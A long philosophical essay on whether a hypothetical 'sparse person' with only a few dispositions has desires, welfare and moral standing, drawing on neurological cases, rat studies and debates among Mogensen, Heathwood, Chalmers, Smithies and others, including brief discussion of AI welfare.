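Akinetic mutism can look like locked-in syndrome, but the patient's muscles and reflexes are normal. She follows things with her eyes but has lost the drive to move or speak. She may still swat a fly or pick up a ringing phone, according to *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury*. These reactions are a little like a robot vacuum turning when something touches its bumper, and her outward behaviour may be as close as any patient's comes to that of the sparse person. It is hard to find out what she experiences, because she hardly speaks.

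Patients with auto-activation deficit, also called athymhormia, can say more about their condition. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three people with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. They had little or no difficulty moving and their intelligence was normal, but they did very little unless prompted. Left alone, a patient like this may sit quietly in the same place all day. Two of the three also had repetitive habits that resembled compulsions.

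Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, write that outside stimulation can completely reverse the problem, but *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes the improvement as partial and temporary.

These patients do almost nothing unasked but can do a great deal when asked, unlike the sparse person, who sweeps the floor all day unasked and doesn't respond to any request. If the house caught fire, someone could get a patient to leave by telling her to. She still has a great many dispositions, but she lacks the thought or impulse that would normally set them off.

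It is less clear whether a patient wants anything while nobody is prompting her. thomasr (2002), in *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain*, quotes Laplane and Dubois's report that patients call their minds "empty, a total blank". This suggests that they have no conscious wishes at such times. But people can have standing desires while thinking of nothing, so a blank mind doesn't prove that they want nothing.

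Her emotions provide more evidence. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* lists a loss of interest in activities that used to motivate the patient. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* adds that these patients usually get little pleasure from anything and that their emotional reactions are weak and brief. By contrast, people with adynamia, another loss of drive that can follow a brain injury, are closer to the blocked version. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* explains that they often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but can't get started.

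Few patients with auto-activation deficit can look back after recovering and say whether they had wanted things all along, because in long-term studies self-started action does not recover much. Patients describe their empty minds while a doctor is questioning them, and the questioning partly lifts them out of the state they are describing.

*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* gives a different account, in which the deficit leaves emotional processing intact but weakens the connection between a reward and the behaviour that would get it. If so, a patient might enjoy a cup of coffee as much as ever when someone brings it, but never go to make one. She might also seem emotionally flat because she shows little of what she feels, and an observer would find it hard to tell whether her feelings were weak or just not expressed.

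Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke 13 patients with auto-activation deficit during the stage of sleep in which most dreams occur, Live Science reports. Some patients described dreams even though their minds were blank by day, according to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013). So a brain that starts few thoughts of its own can still produce experiences, as the sparse person's brain would have to do all day. But the patients could report their dreams only because they could remember them and put them into words, which she can't do.

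These patients are the closest human analogues of the sparse person, but they don't test the sufficiency claim well. Their inner lives seem to have shrunk along with their activity, while the sparse person, at least in the feeling version, has as many feelings as anyone. So even if we were certain that a patient sitting alone wanted nothing, the reason might be that she feels so little, and her case wouldn't show that consciousness can't turn a few simple tendencies into desires.

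### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who reacted little or not at all when someone pricked, pinched or struck her. She never pulled her arm back with any force or tried to avoid the examiner. She could tell sharp objects from blunt ones, but pain did not seem unpleasant to her. The condition is called pain asymbolia, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases.

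In 1988, Berthier and colleagues published a study of six patients with pain asymbolia. All could recognise that a stimulus was painful, but they didn't pull away, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. Five also failed to react to verbal threats. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* quotes the finding that the patients seemed unconcerned about their lack of reaction and unable to learn to protect themselves. It describes asymbolia as a sense of detachment, in which the patient feels that her body is being damaged but the sensation doesn't matter to her.

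The evidence for what causes the condition is weak. Researchers attributed it to damage to the insula, a fold of the cortex, but all six patients had recently had strokes, and the damage often extended to neighbouring areas. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that nobody had replicated the finding when the paper was published. The patient it describes had extensive damage to the insula on both sides of the brain and still found pain distressing.

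Someone with pain asymbolia is like a person in the sensory version, but only with respect to pain. If the reports are accurate, someone can notice a pain without wanting it to stop. Theories that base desire on attraction and aversion would predict this.

However, action-based theories can explain the same patients equally well, because asymbolia removes both the distress and the urge to escape. Deciding between the theories would require a patient like the person in the feeling version, and nobody with asymbolia is like that person.

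### Liking and wanting in rats

The clearest evidence that pleasure can survive without motivation comes from rats. In the 1980s, most researchers, including the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure animals get from food and other rewards. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues had assumed that liking something and wanting it always went together, until their own experiments changed their minds.

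The experimenters first had to measure pleasure separately from motivation. How much a rat eats is a poor measure of pleasure, because a rat that enjoyed food but had no drive to get it would eat very little. So they put sweet or bitter substances directly into the rat's mouth and watched its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, without having to approach the food or decide to swallow it.

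They then used a toxin that destroys the nerve cells that release dopamine. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that this changes how much rats choose to eat but may not change their facial reactions to tastes. Drugs that block dopamine have similar effects. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the rats had lost "wanting" and kept "liking". The quotation marks show that the words name processes researchers can measure in behaviour, whatever the rat consciously feels.

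Another way of measuring pleasure gives a different result. Rats drink sugar water in bursts of licks, and the bursts are shorter when the sugar water is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor also shortens the bursts, as if the sugar had become less enjoyable. Researchers who trust the facial reactions reply that licking depends on motivation as well as pleasure, because a rat has to choose to lick a spout. That is reasonable, but it leaves the case for unchanged pleasure resting largely on one kind of evidence.

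If Berridge and Robinson are right, the rats are like the feeling version when it comes to food. They enjoy sugar when it arrives but do little to get it. Unlike the sparse person, they show their enjoyment in their behaviour, by licking their lips.

The experiments also raise a problem for the feeling version, which gives the sparse person human-like affect without distinguishing pleasure from attraction. A rat without dopamine seems to enjoy sugar in its mouth, but it may not have felt drawn to the sugar beforehand. Feeling drawn to something may depend on the same brain system as being motivated to get it. If so, a sparse person might enjoy the smell of coffee without ever feeling attracted to it. She would still want coffee according to the simple hedonic theory, but perhaps not according to Smithies and Weiss's.

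### Why no patient is like her

Feeling can clearly survive the loss of movement, and pleasure can probably survive the loss of much of the motivation that normally goes with it. The sparse person would have to lose much more than this, including any tendency to think about what she feels, remember it or mention it when asked.

No known patient is like her, partly because doctors could not recognise such a patient. They learn about a patient's inner life from what she says, how she moves or how her brain responds to a request. Anyone who gives them good evidence of a rich inner life therefore has many more than five dispositions. A sparse person could be in hospital today, and her doctors would probably believe she was unconscious.

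The other reason is that feeling and activity may not be able to separate so completely in human brains. If the two were independent, damage to the basal ganglia might stop people from starting actions but leave their minds lively. People with adynamia do seem to keep their plans and goals, but patients with auto-activation deficit report empty minds, and most accounts of them also describe blunted emotions. This suggests that the systems that start actions also help to start thoughts and sustain feelings. The evidence is inconclusive because there are few such patients, and damage large enough to stop someone from acting may affect her feelings simply because the areas involved are close together.

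Even a strong connection of this kind would only be a fact about how human brains work. Illness or injury would then be unlikely ever to produce a sparse person, but a differently organised brain might still have the feelings without the activity.

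## Whether fulfilling her desires would benefit her

Suppose that such a brain existed and that the woman who had it wanted a few things. Getting them might not make her better off, although it would be natural to think it would. People sometimes get what they want without benefiting at all, and the desires whose fulfillment doesn't benefit them are much like a bare tendency to linger over dirt.

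### From desires to moral standing

According to the desire-fulfilment theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants and badly to the extent that she doesn't. Its main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain affect welfare, and objective list theories, on which goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. An objective list could include things that a person would not care about at all, and it seems that such things can't be good for her. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention this as an advantage of the desire theory over objective list theories.

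The theory is one premise in an argument that leads from having desires to having moral standing:

1. It is good in itself for someone to have a desire fulfilled.
2. The sparse person has desires that events can fulfil.
3. Anyone who can have something that is good in itself for her is a welfare subject.
4. Every welfare subject has moral standing.
5. Therefore, the sparse person has moral standing.

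None of the premises is about consciousness. Mogensen reports that the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford have used similar reasoning to conclude that something with no capacity for consciousness could be a welfare subject. On this reasoning, if the vacuum wants to recharge, it is a welfare subject, and unplugging its dock would harm it.

Mogensen grants that anyone who can have such goods is a welfare subject, and that welfare subjects have moral standing. He objects that almost nobody thinks the fulfilment of just any desire is good for a person. Defenders of the theory have proposed several limits:

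- Some count only desires for things that people want for their own sake. The sparse person's desires all pass, because she never wants one thing as a means to another.
- Some count only desires about the person's own life. A desire for a clean floor would probably fail. But Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, rejects this limit because someone whose heart's desire is that her team should win is better off when it does.
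- Some count only what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This deals with someone who craves cherry pie without knowing that she is allergic to cherries. It is hard to apply to the sparse person, who can't take in facts. A version of her who could would have many more dispositions, and perhaps different desires.

Heathwood doesn't adopt any of these limits. He thinks that what matters is the way in which a person wants something.

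### Being moved and being attracted

In the behavioural sense, someone wants a thing if she is disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it. In the attitudinal sense, she wants it only if it appeals to her. Mogensen illustrates the difference with President George H. W. Bush, who said he hadn't wanted to agree to some of the Democrats' demands but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. Since he agreed voluntarily, he did want to in the behavioural sense. Heathwood, like Wayne Sumner before him, argues that only fulfilling attitudinal desires makes a life go better.

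In one of Heathwood's examples, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of a pizza, but you say you're full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you would make the same choice again because you think it was right and selfless. You made a sacrifice, and Heathwood can explain this by saying that the pizza appealed to you and going without it didn't. If behavioural desires counted, you would instead have done what was best for yourself, since you did what you most wanted to do in the behavioural sense.

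Derek Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't painful unless it goes unfulfilled for an hour, and Parfit gives you a lifetime's supply, so you can always fulfil it at once. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If every fulfilled desire made your life better, Parfit would have done you a great favour, which is hard to believe. On Heathwood's view, the injections don't benefit you because you are driven to take the drug without being attracted to it.

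The sparse person's trips to her chair are a lot like the injections. Whenever her energy runs low, she sits down, and nothing stops her. If these trips counted as fulfilled desires that benefited her, someone could improve her life by making her tire more quickly and, by the same reasoning, a manufacturer could improve a vacuum's life by fitting a smaller battery.

Some desires are also too idle for their fulfillment to benefit anyone. Heathwood borrows a story about Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton when she hears another visitor remark how horrible it would be if one ate you. Lois agrees, and so forms a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur, which is fulfilled. She has one more fulfilled desire than she would have had without the remark, but she is no better off. Similarly, suppose a sparse person is disposed to back away from stairs but lives in a bungalow and never falls down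 any. This doesn't benefit her unless she cares about it.

Anna and Maya make the same movements as they sweep, but Anna is drawn to clean boards while Maya is absorbed in music. If five dispositions are enough for a behavioural desire, both have a behavioural desire for a clean floor. Only Anna has an attitudinal desire for it, so only she benefits when the floor is clean. She would benefit just as much if somebody else swept it, because her own sweeping helps her only by making the floor clean.

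Donald Bruckner has defended a stricter condition, on which a desire counts only if the person could describe its object in a way that shows others what attracts her. Anna couldn't describe anything, but neither could a newborn who wants milk, and it would be strange to conclude that getting milk fulfils no desire that matters for the newborn's welfare. Anna does meet the simpler condition proposed in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, on which a desire counts if, and because, something about its object attracts the person who has it.

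### What attraction consists in

Whether a vacuum could benefit too depends on what it takes for something to appeal to you. Eden Lin thinks it takes a certain kind of experience. In a passage Mogensen quotes, Lin writes that wanting something in the attitudinal sense is partly "to feel a certain way about it". If so, a vacuum can't have attitudinal desires, and neither can someone in the sensory version of the case, who has no feelings for or against anything.

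Mogensen's view is similar. He thinks attitudinal desire involves a positive emotion or similar state directed at the thing wanted, or a disposition to have one. The large difference is that he thinks such states may be unconscious. For example, a driver struggling to control a skidding car may not notice any fear until the car stops and she sees how deep her fingernails have dug into the steering wheel. If people are conscious only of what they attend to, her fear during the skid was unconscious.

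He also cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how people said they felt, but they affected how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank. Critics reply that the faces may have caused conscious feelings too slight or too brief to report.

If Mogensen is right, a person in the sensory version might be attracted to clean boards without feeling anything, and perhaps a vacuum might be too. Mogensen's discussion of fruit flies suggests what would count as evidence of this. When a shadow repeatedly passes overhead, as a predator's would, flies walk and hop more with each pass and take tens of seconds to calm down. The shadow also affects whether hungry flies return to their food. By contrast, a vacuum that has just backed away from a staircase carries on as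 if nothing had happened, and so does the sparse person. Her behaviour doesn't suggest an unconscious emotion, although it wouldn't reveal a conscious one either.

Mogensen uses a story of Kagan's to show that unconscious emotions could matter morally. In it, a civilisation of robots have families and make art but have no experiences. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother rushes up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would be wrong to go on, because the robots have preferences that guide what they do. Mogensen agrees but thinks that the robots' emotions explain why it would be wrong. Corporations also act on preferences, but people aren't horrified when a court breaks one up. Mogensen doesn't put much weight on the story, since it is hard to imagine the mother's desperate pleading without imagining that she feels something.

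Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a way to explain attraction without mentioning experience or emotion. They focus on language agents, AI systems that use a language model to record what they observe and plan what to do. They suggest that such an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it became disposed to perform it by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This rules out drug cravings and mere habits, which arise in other ways.

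The account would also rule out everything the sparse person does, because she never reasons about how to achieve anything. Anna's sweeping wouldn't count, however much the clean boards delighted her. The account also seems to get the pizza case wrong. It implies that giving up the slice genuinely attracts you, because you want to be unselfish and work out that this means giving it up.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also describe a compulsion, more loosely, as a disposition that doesn't come from any ordinary process. That test would give the opposite result about the sparse person. Her five tendencies are ordinary for her, just as a vacuum's are for a vacuum, so none of them would count as a compulsion.

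*AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing accounts of genuine desire fit poorly with people's judgements about cases. It proposes two others, both of which suggest that if an AI system can have desires, it can have genuine ones. Either account would leave little room for the idea that fulfilling a desire can benefit someone only if the desire involves feeling.

### Adding consciousness to a zombie

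Consciousness might be a background condition rather than part of any desire, so that fulfilled desires benefit whoever has them as long as she is conscious. This would be the welfare counterpart of the plain sufficiency claim. On this view, a clean floor would benefit Maya as much as Anna, but it would not benefit the vacuum.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject any such background condition. They defend a principle called Simple Connection, on which an individual is a welfare subject if and only if it can have at least one welfare good, meaning something that makes a welfare subject's life go better. They argue for it partly with the case of the zombie that gains a white visual field or a constant mild pleasure. Fulfilling its desires seems to do it no more good than before, so merely being conscious doesn't make fulfilled desires beneficial. If consciousness matters to welfare, it must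 matter through its connection with particular welfare goods.

Most philosophers of welfare don't think that consciousness matters in this way either. They accept that some things can benefit a person without affecting her experience, such as the success of a project she never hears about.

The same thought experiment can be applied to a vacuum. If a clean floor does an ordinary vacuum no good, giving the machine a white visual field wouldn't change that. A constant mild pleasure might be good for the vacuum, but that benefit would have nothing to do with the floor. Mogensen's account of attraction suggests why. An emotion can be about a clean floor, but a general feeling of contentment may not be about anything, in which case it can't make any particular thing appealing.

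Maya has as much experience as anyone. She hears the cello, sees the boards and feels the broom in her hands, yet a clean floor still seems to do nothing for her, because she has no feelings about it. Her case answers the suspicion that a white field is just too little experience to make a difference and that more would be enough, as enough grains of sand make a heap.

Some welfare goods may still involve consciousness, as Lin thinks attitudinal desires do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini complain that it is ad hoc to invent special kinds of desire to save the link between consciousness and welfare. But Sumner and Heathwood had independent reasons to limit the theory to things that attract people, and their examples involve ordinary humans rather than zombies or machines. The complaint is stronger against Lin's further claim that attraction must be felt. The person who gives up the pizza does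 feel drawn to it, so we can't learn from the example whether an attraction she didn't feel would have mattered.

### Veit's reply

Veit thinks that only beings capable of pleasure, pain or other good or bad experiences are welfare subjects, even if they can be better off in ways they don't experience. He objects that the reasoning behind Simple Connection, which comes from Lin, supports only half of it, namely that anything that can have welfare goods is a welfare subject. This isn't much of an objection, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need only that half to conclude that an unconscious being is a welfare subject if it can have welfare goods.

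Veit's example of plants is more troubling for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Health plausibly belongs on an objective list of goods, and an orchid can be healthy, but orchids don't have welfare. Veit concludes that health is good only for conscious subjects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that nothing without a mind has welfare. But that is itself a condition on who can benefit, so they would need a specific reason to reject Veit's requirement of consciousness.

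Veit also asks what you would think if you found out you had been working unconsciously towards something that had never appealed to you. He says he wouldn't consider himself better off for achieving it, and that only desires he has experienced at least once matter to his welfare. Anna's desire for a clean floor passes this test, but Maya's tendency to clean the floor doesn't. However, Heathwood could explain the same judgement by saying that the goal never attracted Veit, without adding that attraction must be conscious.

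Both sides accept that someone's life can improve while she is asleep. If a neighbour mops Anna's floor overnight, she may be better off before she wakes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is a problem for anyone who thinks welfare requires consciousness. Such a person has to say that welfare requires only the capacity for consciousness, and then a being that never had an experience could be a welfare subject. Veit accepts this implication. He imagines scientists printing a copy of a human being, keeping it frozen and destroying it five years later without waking it. He thinks the copy would be a welfare subject with a welfare level of zero.

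*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* implies that the neighbour's mopping does Anna no good while she sleeps. On this theory, a person benefits at a given moment only if she is then aware both that something is so and that she wants it to be so. When Anna wakes, she sees the clean boards and feels drawn to them. She benefits if feeling drawn to them counts as being aware that she wants them. But if that awareness requires thinking about her desire, she never benefits from anything.

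Headaches are a problem for the theory even if feeling is enough. An ordinary person can be glad for an hour after her headache stops. The sparse person's aversion to her headache may end at the same moment as the pain, so she would never be aware of wanting it gone once it was. It would be absurd to conclude that curing it does nothing for her. Mogensen describes a way to avoid this conclusion, which is to treat aversion as the opposite of desire and say that it is bad in itself for someone when a thing she is averse to happens. On this view, the headache harms her for as long as it lasts, and a cure stops the harm.

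### How much good a few desires could do

If Anna wants only a clean floor and always has one, she has everything she wants. Whether this makes her life good depends on how the desire-fulfillment theory adds up fulfilled desires. Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most desire theorists agree that fulfilling a person's stronger desire benefits them more and frustrating one is worse for them. They agree less about whether it matters how long the person has the desire.

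The simplest method adds the strengths of the fulfilled desires and subtracts the strengths of the frustrated ones. Another calculates what share of the total the fulfilled desires make up. Suppose we rate strength from 1 to 10 and compare Anna with Nora, an ordinary woman with a hundred desires.

| Person | Fulfilled | Frustrated | Balance | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | One desire of strength 5 | None | +5 | 100% |
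| Anna with a bad headache | One desire of strength 5 | One aversion of strength 9 | −4 | 36% |
| Nora | 80 desires of strength 5 | 20 desires of strength 5 | +300 | 80% |

The balance seems a better measure than the share. If the share were the right measure, Anna without a headache would have a perfect life and Nora should envy her. A surgeon could also benefit Nora by removing every desire except one that was easy to fulfil, but few people would agree to that operation. Measured by the balance, Anna's life is good for her but contains very little.

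Some people with few desires seem to live well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Fred Feldman's character Stoicus, who wants only peace and quiet, gets exactly that and dies happy. But Stoicus is also satisfied with his life, so he can think about it as a whole. Parfit suggested that the desires that matter are those about one's whole life or a large part of it, because someone could prefer a life without the drug even though it contained fewer fulfilled desires. Anna has no opinion about her life as a whole, so on Parfit's suggestion nothing, including years of pain, would make it go well or badly.

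Heathwood has another objection to relying on such preferences. He imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto herself to save five strangers. She prefers the life in which she does this, but it is plainly not the best one for her. Adding up desires over time avoids this mistake, since a longer life would have contained many more fulfilled desires. But it brings back the problem of the drug, unless only desires that involve attraction count.

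Adding up Anna's fulfilled desires also requires a way to count them. She might have one lasting desire for clean boards, or forty short ones as she crosses forty dirty patches. If the number matters, we could multiply her welfare by describing her differently, just as we could multiply her dispositions by splitting her tendency to back away from drops into one for each staircase. It would be better to measure how strongly things attract her and for how long, although desire theorists disagree about whether a desire's duration matters.

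The strength of a desire must also mean how strongly the sparse person is attracted to something, not how reliably the desire determines what she does. She always backs away from the stairs, even when there is dirt at the top, but she may feel only faint unease about the drop and a powerful attraction to the boards.

The theory gives no weight to variety in itself. If Maya hears her favourite phrase a hundred times and longs for it just as much each time, this counts the same as fulfilling a hundred different desires of the same strength and length. Anyone who thinks her life still lacks something important may be relying on an objective list of goods that includes friendship and achievement, since she has neither. Some objective list theorists hold that a good life for any creature consists in developing and using the capacities that make it the kind of creature it is. By that standard,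 a cat can live very well without friends or books, but a human being who only sweeps and listens can't.

Strong feelings could give the sparse person a lot of welfare even if she had few desires, but they could also make her life terrible. Nora takes a pill when her head hurts and asks for help if that doesn't work. The sparse person does neither, so how well her life goes depends almost entirely on luck and other people. A single long headache could outweigh all the benefit she gets from clean floors, and no one could tell from her behavior that she had it.

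## Whether experience alone gives moral standing

Anyone who knew about the sparse person's headache would have a reason to help her, and that reason doesn't seem to depend on whether she has desires. Even if she has none, or none whose fulfilment would benefit her, she might still matter morally because of what she experiences.

Philosophers who base moral standing on consciousness disagree about what kind it requires. According to inclusive sentientism, a being has standing if and only if it is capable of consciousness of any kind. According to affective sentientism, it has standing if and only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Chalmers is sympathetic to the inclusive view and thinks the affective view is almost obviously false. Smithies defends the affective view in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. Both views imply that the person in the feeling version has standing,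 but only the inclusive view implies that the person in the sensory version does.

### Suffering without desire

In the feeling version, a hot stove hurts the sparse person as much as it would hurt anyone. If the capacity for suffering is enough for moral standing, she has moral standing regardless of whether she would pull her hand away, what she thinks about the pain, or whether any of her five dispositions has anything to do with it. Someone who left the stove on when they could easily turn it off would then wrong her.

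One objection is that pain is bad for people only because they don't want it. Pain asymbolia seems to support this, since patients with the condition feel pain without minding it. If the sparse person has no desires, she doesn't want her pain to stop, so perhaps it isn't bad for her.

Whether this objection works depends on what it means for pain to be unwanted. If it means that the pain feels awful and the sufferer is averse to it, then the sparse person's pain is unwanted, because the feeling version gives her the affect that patients with asymbolia lack. The objection would then show that she has at least one desire, and she would keep her moral standing.

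Calling the pain unwanted could instead mean that the sufferer is disposed to do something about it. In that case the sparse person's pain isn't unwanted, but the objection implies that a dentist could make drilling better for a patient with a drug that removes every inclination to pull away and leaves the pain exactly as it was. That is very hard to accept, because the drug would only make the dentist's job easier. Smithies makes the same point about Lewis's madman, whose pain is surely bad for him although he isn't motivated to relieve it.

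Perhaps desire also requires more thought than the sparse person is capable of. Smithies allows that a primitive creature might have no desires and still feel pleasure or displeasure in ways that affect its welfare. On that view, the sparse person's pain could be bad for her even if she has no desires.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs has proposed that moral standing requires conscious states that can motivate. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* sets out Roelofs's argument, which includes the premise that a being's interests must be able to motivate it. The woman with her hand on the stove is a problem for this premise. Her pain can't motivate her as she actually is, so if the premise requires that, she has no standing, however much she suffers. Roelofs could reply that pain is the kind of state that can motivate, even if something else about her stops it from doing so.

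### Vulcans

In the sensory version, nothing feels good or bad to the sparse person. Chalmers argues that a being like this can have standing, using the example of what he calls philosophical Vulcans. They are conscious beings who perceive, think and act but, unlike Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, cannot feel any pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. They may still try to advance science or help those around them because they judge these things important.

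The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Philosophical Vulcans are possible.
2. It would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and about as bad as killing a human.
3. The best explanation is that Vulcans have moral standing, and about as much of it as humans.
4. Therefore, moral standing doesn't require affect.

Some people reject the first premise because they think every experience feels at least slightly good or bad. Chalmers replies that much of what we perceive and think seems neutral, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point between positive and negative.

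The second premise is an intuition, and not everybody shares it. The philosopher David DeGrazia imagines angels who have no feelings and who aim to do certain things simply because they are right. He thinks the angels have nothing at stake, since they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. Shepherd finds both this judgement and its opposite somewhat compelling.

Smithies is drawn to the intuition about Vulcans but warns that they are easy to imagine wrongly. Someone may imagine a Vulcan without bodily pleasures but forget to remove the other pleasures too. For example, an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has numbed all sensation can still be pleased that he survived, but a Vulcan couldn't be. It is just as easy to make this mistake about the sensory version, by imagining that the sparse person enjoys the smell of coffee.

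Smithies also rejects the third premise. Destroying a rainforest for a quicker commute would be monstrous even if the forest mattered only because of what it does for beings who have standing, and the same could be true of killing Vulcans. Chalmers replies that he still finds killing a Vulcan just about as bad even if the death has no consequences for anyone else with standing. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, has the same reaction to a world where no being with feelings values the Vulcans.

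Chalmers also considers people whose feelings are all extremely faint. It would be monstrous to say that they matter much less than other people. But if they matter about as much as anyone, it is hard to see how the tiny difference between them and Vulcans could make a huge moral difference.

This argument is less persuasive for the sparse person. A scientist whose feelings fade keeps her projects, friends and opinions, so she still seems to have a lot to lose when the feelings are gone. The sparse person's headaches become milder and her pleasures weaker, until nothing is left that could be good or bad for her. If she then stops mattering, the moral change isn't sudden, because she had less and less at stake as her feelings faded.

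### Why the sparse person is not a Vulcan

Even if Vulcans have full standing, they may have it because they have goals, reasons for pursuing them and opinions about what is worth doing, all of which the sparse person lacks. Killing a Vulcan scientist would end her research, while killing the sparse person in the sensory version would end sights, sounds and smells that she neither likes nor dislikes.

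Chalmers explains the moral standing of Vulcans by their conscious thought and their experience of acting, and he is reasonably confident that either would be enough for standing. He doesn't rely on sensory experience, which he is only "somewhat inclined" to say is enough for partial standing.

This leaves the sparse person one possible claim to standing. When an ordinary person sweeps or walks, she feels that she is doing it. If the sparse person feels this too, she has a little of the experience of acting. But she may feel only her arms and legs moving, since she doesn't choose to sweep or try to achieve anything by it. A Vulcan carrying out a plan experiences much more than that.

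The intuition that Vulcans matter is even less likely to carry over to the sparse person once we consider zombies. Shepherd asks why Vulcans matter, and one possible answer is that they are sophisticated agents. But a zombie Vulcan would seemingly have the same plans, values and goals, so if agency is the explanation, zombies would matter too. Shepherd finds this conclusion tempting. Someone who accepts it has no reason to extend moral standing to the sparse person, because she has a Vulcan's sensory experience but none of its agency.

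Chalmers can resist the conclusion about zombies by holding that desires without affect give a being standing only if it is conscious. Shepherd considers this kind of view ad hoc unless someone can explain why agency needs consciousness to count. Even if consciousness and agency together were enough for standing, that wouldn't give the sparse person standing, because she is conscious but lacks agency.

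### Smithies's argument, premise by premise

Smithies doesn't rest the case for affective sentientism on intuitions about Vulcans. He argues for it from a connection between welfare and reasons:

1. A being is a welfare subject only if it has desires or other favourable attitudes that give it reasons to act.
2. Attitudes can do this only by disposing the being to feel pleasure or displeasure.
3. Therefore, a being with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure isn't a welfare subject.
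4. Only welfare subjects have moral standing.
5. Therefore, a being with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure has no moral standing.

The second premise has caused the most disagreement. Chalmers thinks that a Vulcan who judges science to be important has a reason to pursue it. Smithies replies that such a judgement provides no reason beyond those that support it. Chalmers answers that a similar argument would show that beliefs about mathematics need support from outside mathematics. Beliefs about value, like mathematical ones, might rest on intuition or support one another.

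Chalmers seems right about this, but his point doesn't affect the sparse person's case, because she doesn't judge that science or anything else is important.

Rejecting the fourth premise wouldn't help her either. Mogensen agrees that welfare requires affect, but thinks a being without welfare could have standing because it is autonomous, meaning that it governs itself by its own rational judgements. The sparse person makes no such judgements.

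So in the sensory version, her moral standing depends on rejecting the first premise. The premise draws on Peter Railton's view that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Otherwise, her own good might not appeal to her at all. Chalmers isn't much inclined to accept this. He thinks consciousness can be good for a being that has no attitude towards it, and that a very simple conscious being would find its experience attractive if it were rational enough.

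That last suggestion doesn't help much. To become rational enough to appreciate her experience, the sparse person would have to gain a capacity for thought and some way of finding things attractive. She would then value the sight of floorboards, but that doesn't show that the sight is good for her as she is now, when she is indifferent to it.

### A rich experience that nobody enjoys

Smithies supports the first premise with the example of the Blob, a creature that drifts on the ocean floor. It has a meagre stream of sensations, perceptions and thoughts, but it can't move itself and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. When it sees something red, it may think, "That is red." But we couldn't benefit it by bringing red things closer or harm it by taking them away.

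The person in the sensory version has fewer thoughts than the Blob but much richer sensations. Shepherd doubts that richer sensations confer moral standing. If an experience of slight brightness has no moral importance, it isn't clear why adding colours, sounds and textures would create any. He imagines laboratory-grown brain tissue that has developed something like a visual cortex and receives light. It might have a wide range of vivid visual experiences, but its interests seem no greater than a plant's.

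Supporters of the inclusive view need to explain why such experience matters. Chalmers suggests that consciousness directly acquaints a being with parts of reality, so that things can mean something to it. Shepherd thinks this is the best explanation available. But acquaintance with a slight breeze on one's arm doesn't seem to have any moral importance, so he thinks the explanation works better if the thing experienced is itself valuable. Perhaps the grain of the floorboards is beautiful, and the sparse person is in direct contact with its beauty. But it is doubtful whether anyone can experience something as beautiful while feeling nothing about it.

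Her experience could also be valuable without being good for her. Smithies borrows an example from G. E. Moore, who imagined two worlds that no one would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. The beautiful world seems better, although it isn't better for anybody. Likewise, a house with the sparse person in it may contain something wonderful that a house with only a vacuum lacks, but it doesn't follow that we would harm her by ending her experience.

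Smithies says that if an accident were going to leave him in a permanent coma, he wouldn't care whether he spent it unconscious or with a monotonous tune running through his head. Someone else might prefer the tune, or much prefer a lifetime of varied sights and smells. But that preference would come from what they wanted before the accident, and the sparse person has never wanted anything of the kind.

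### Attitudes and interests

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that all welfare depends on feelings. He asks which mental capacities give a being psychological interests, the interests it has because of its mind. He begins with a consciousness that can experience colours but has no emotional or other response to them. Destroying it might be a shame but would not wrong it, just as we don't wrong a willing volunteer by showing her a red square and then leaving her in darkness.

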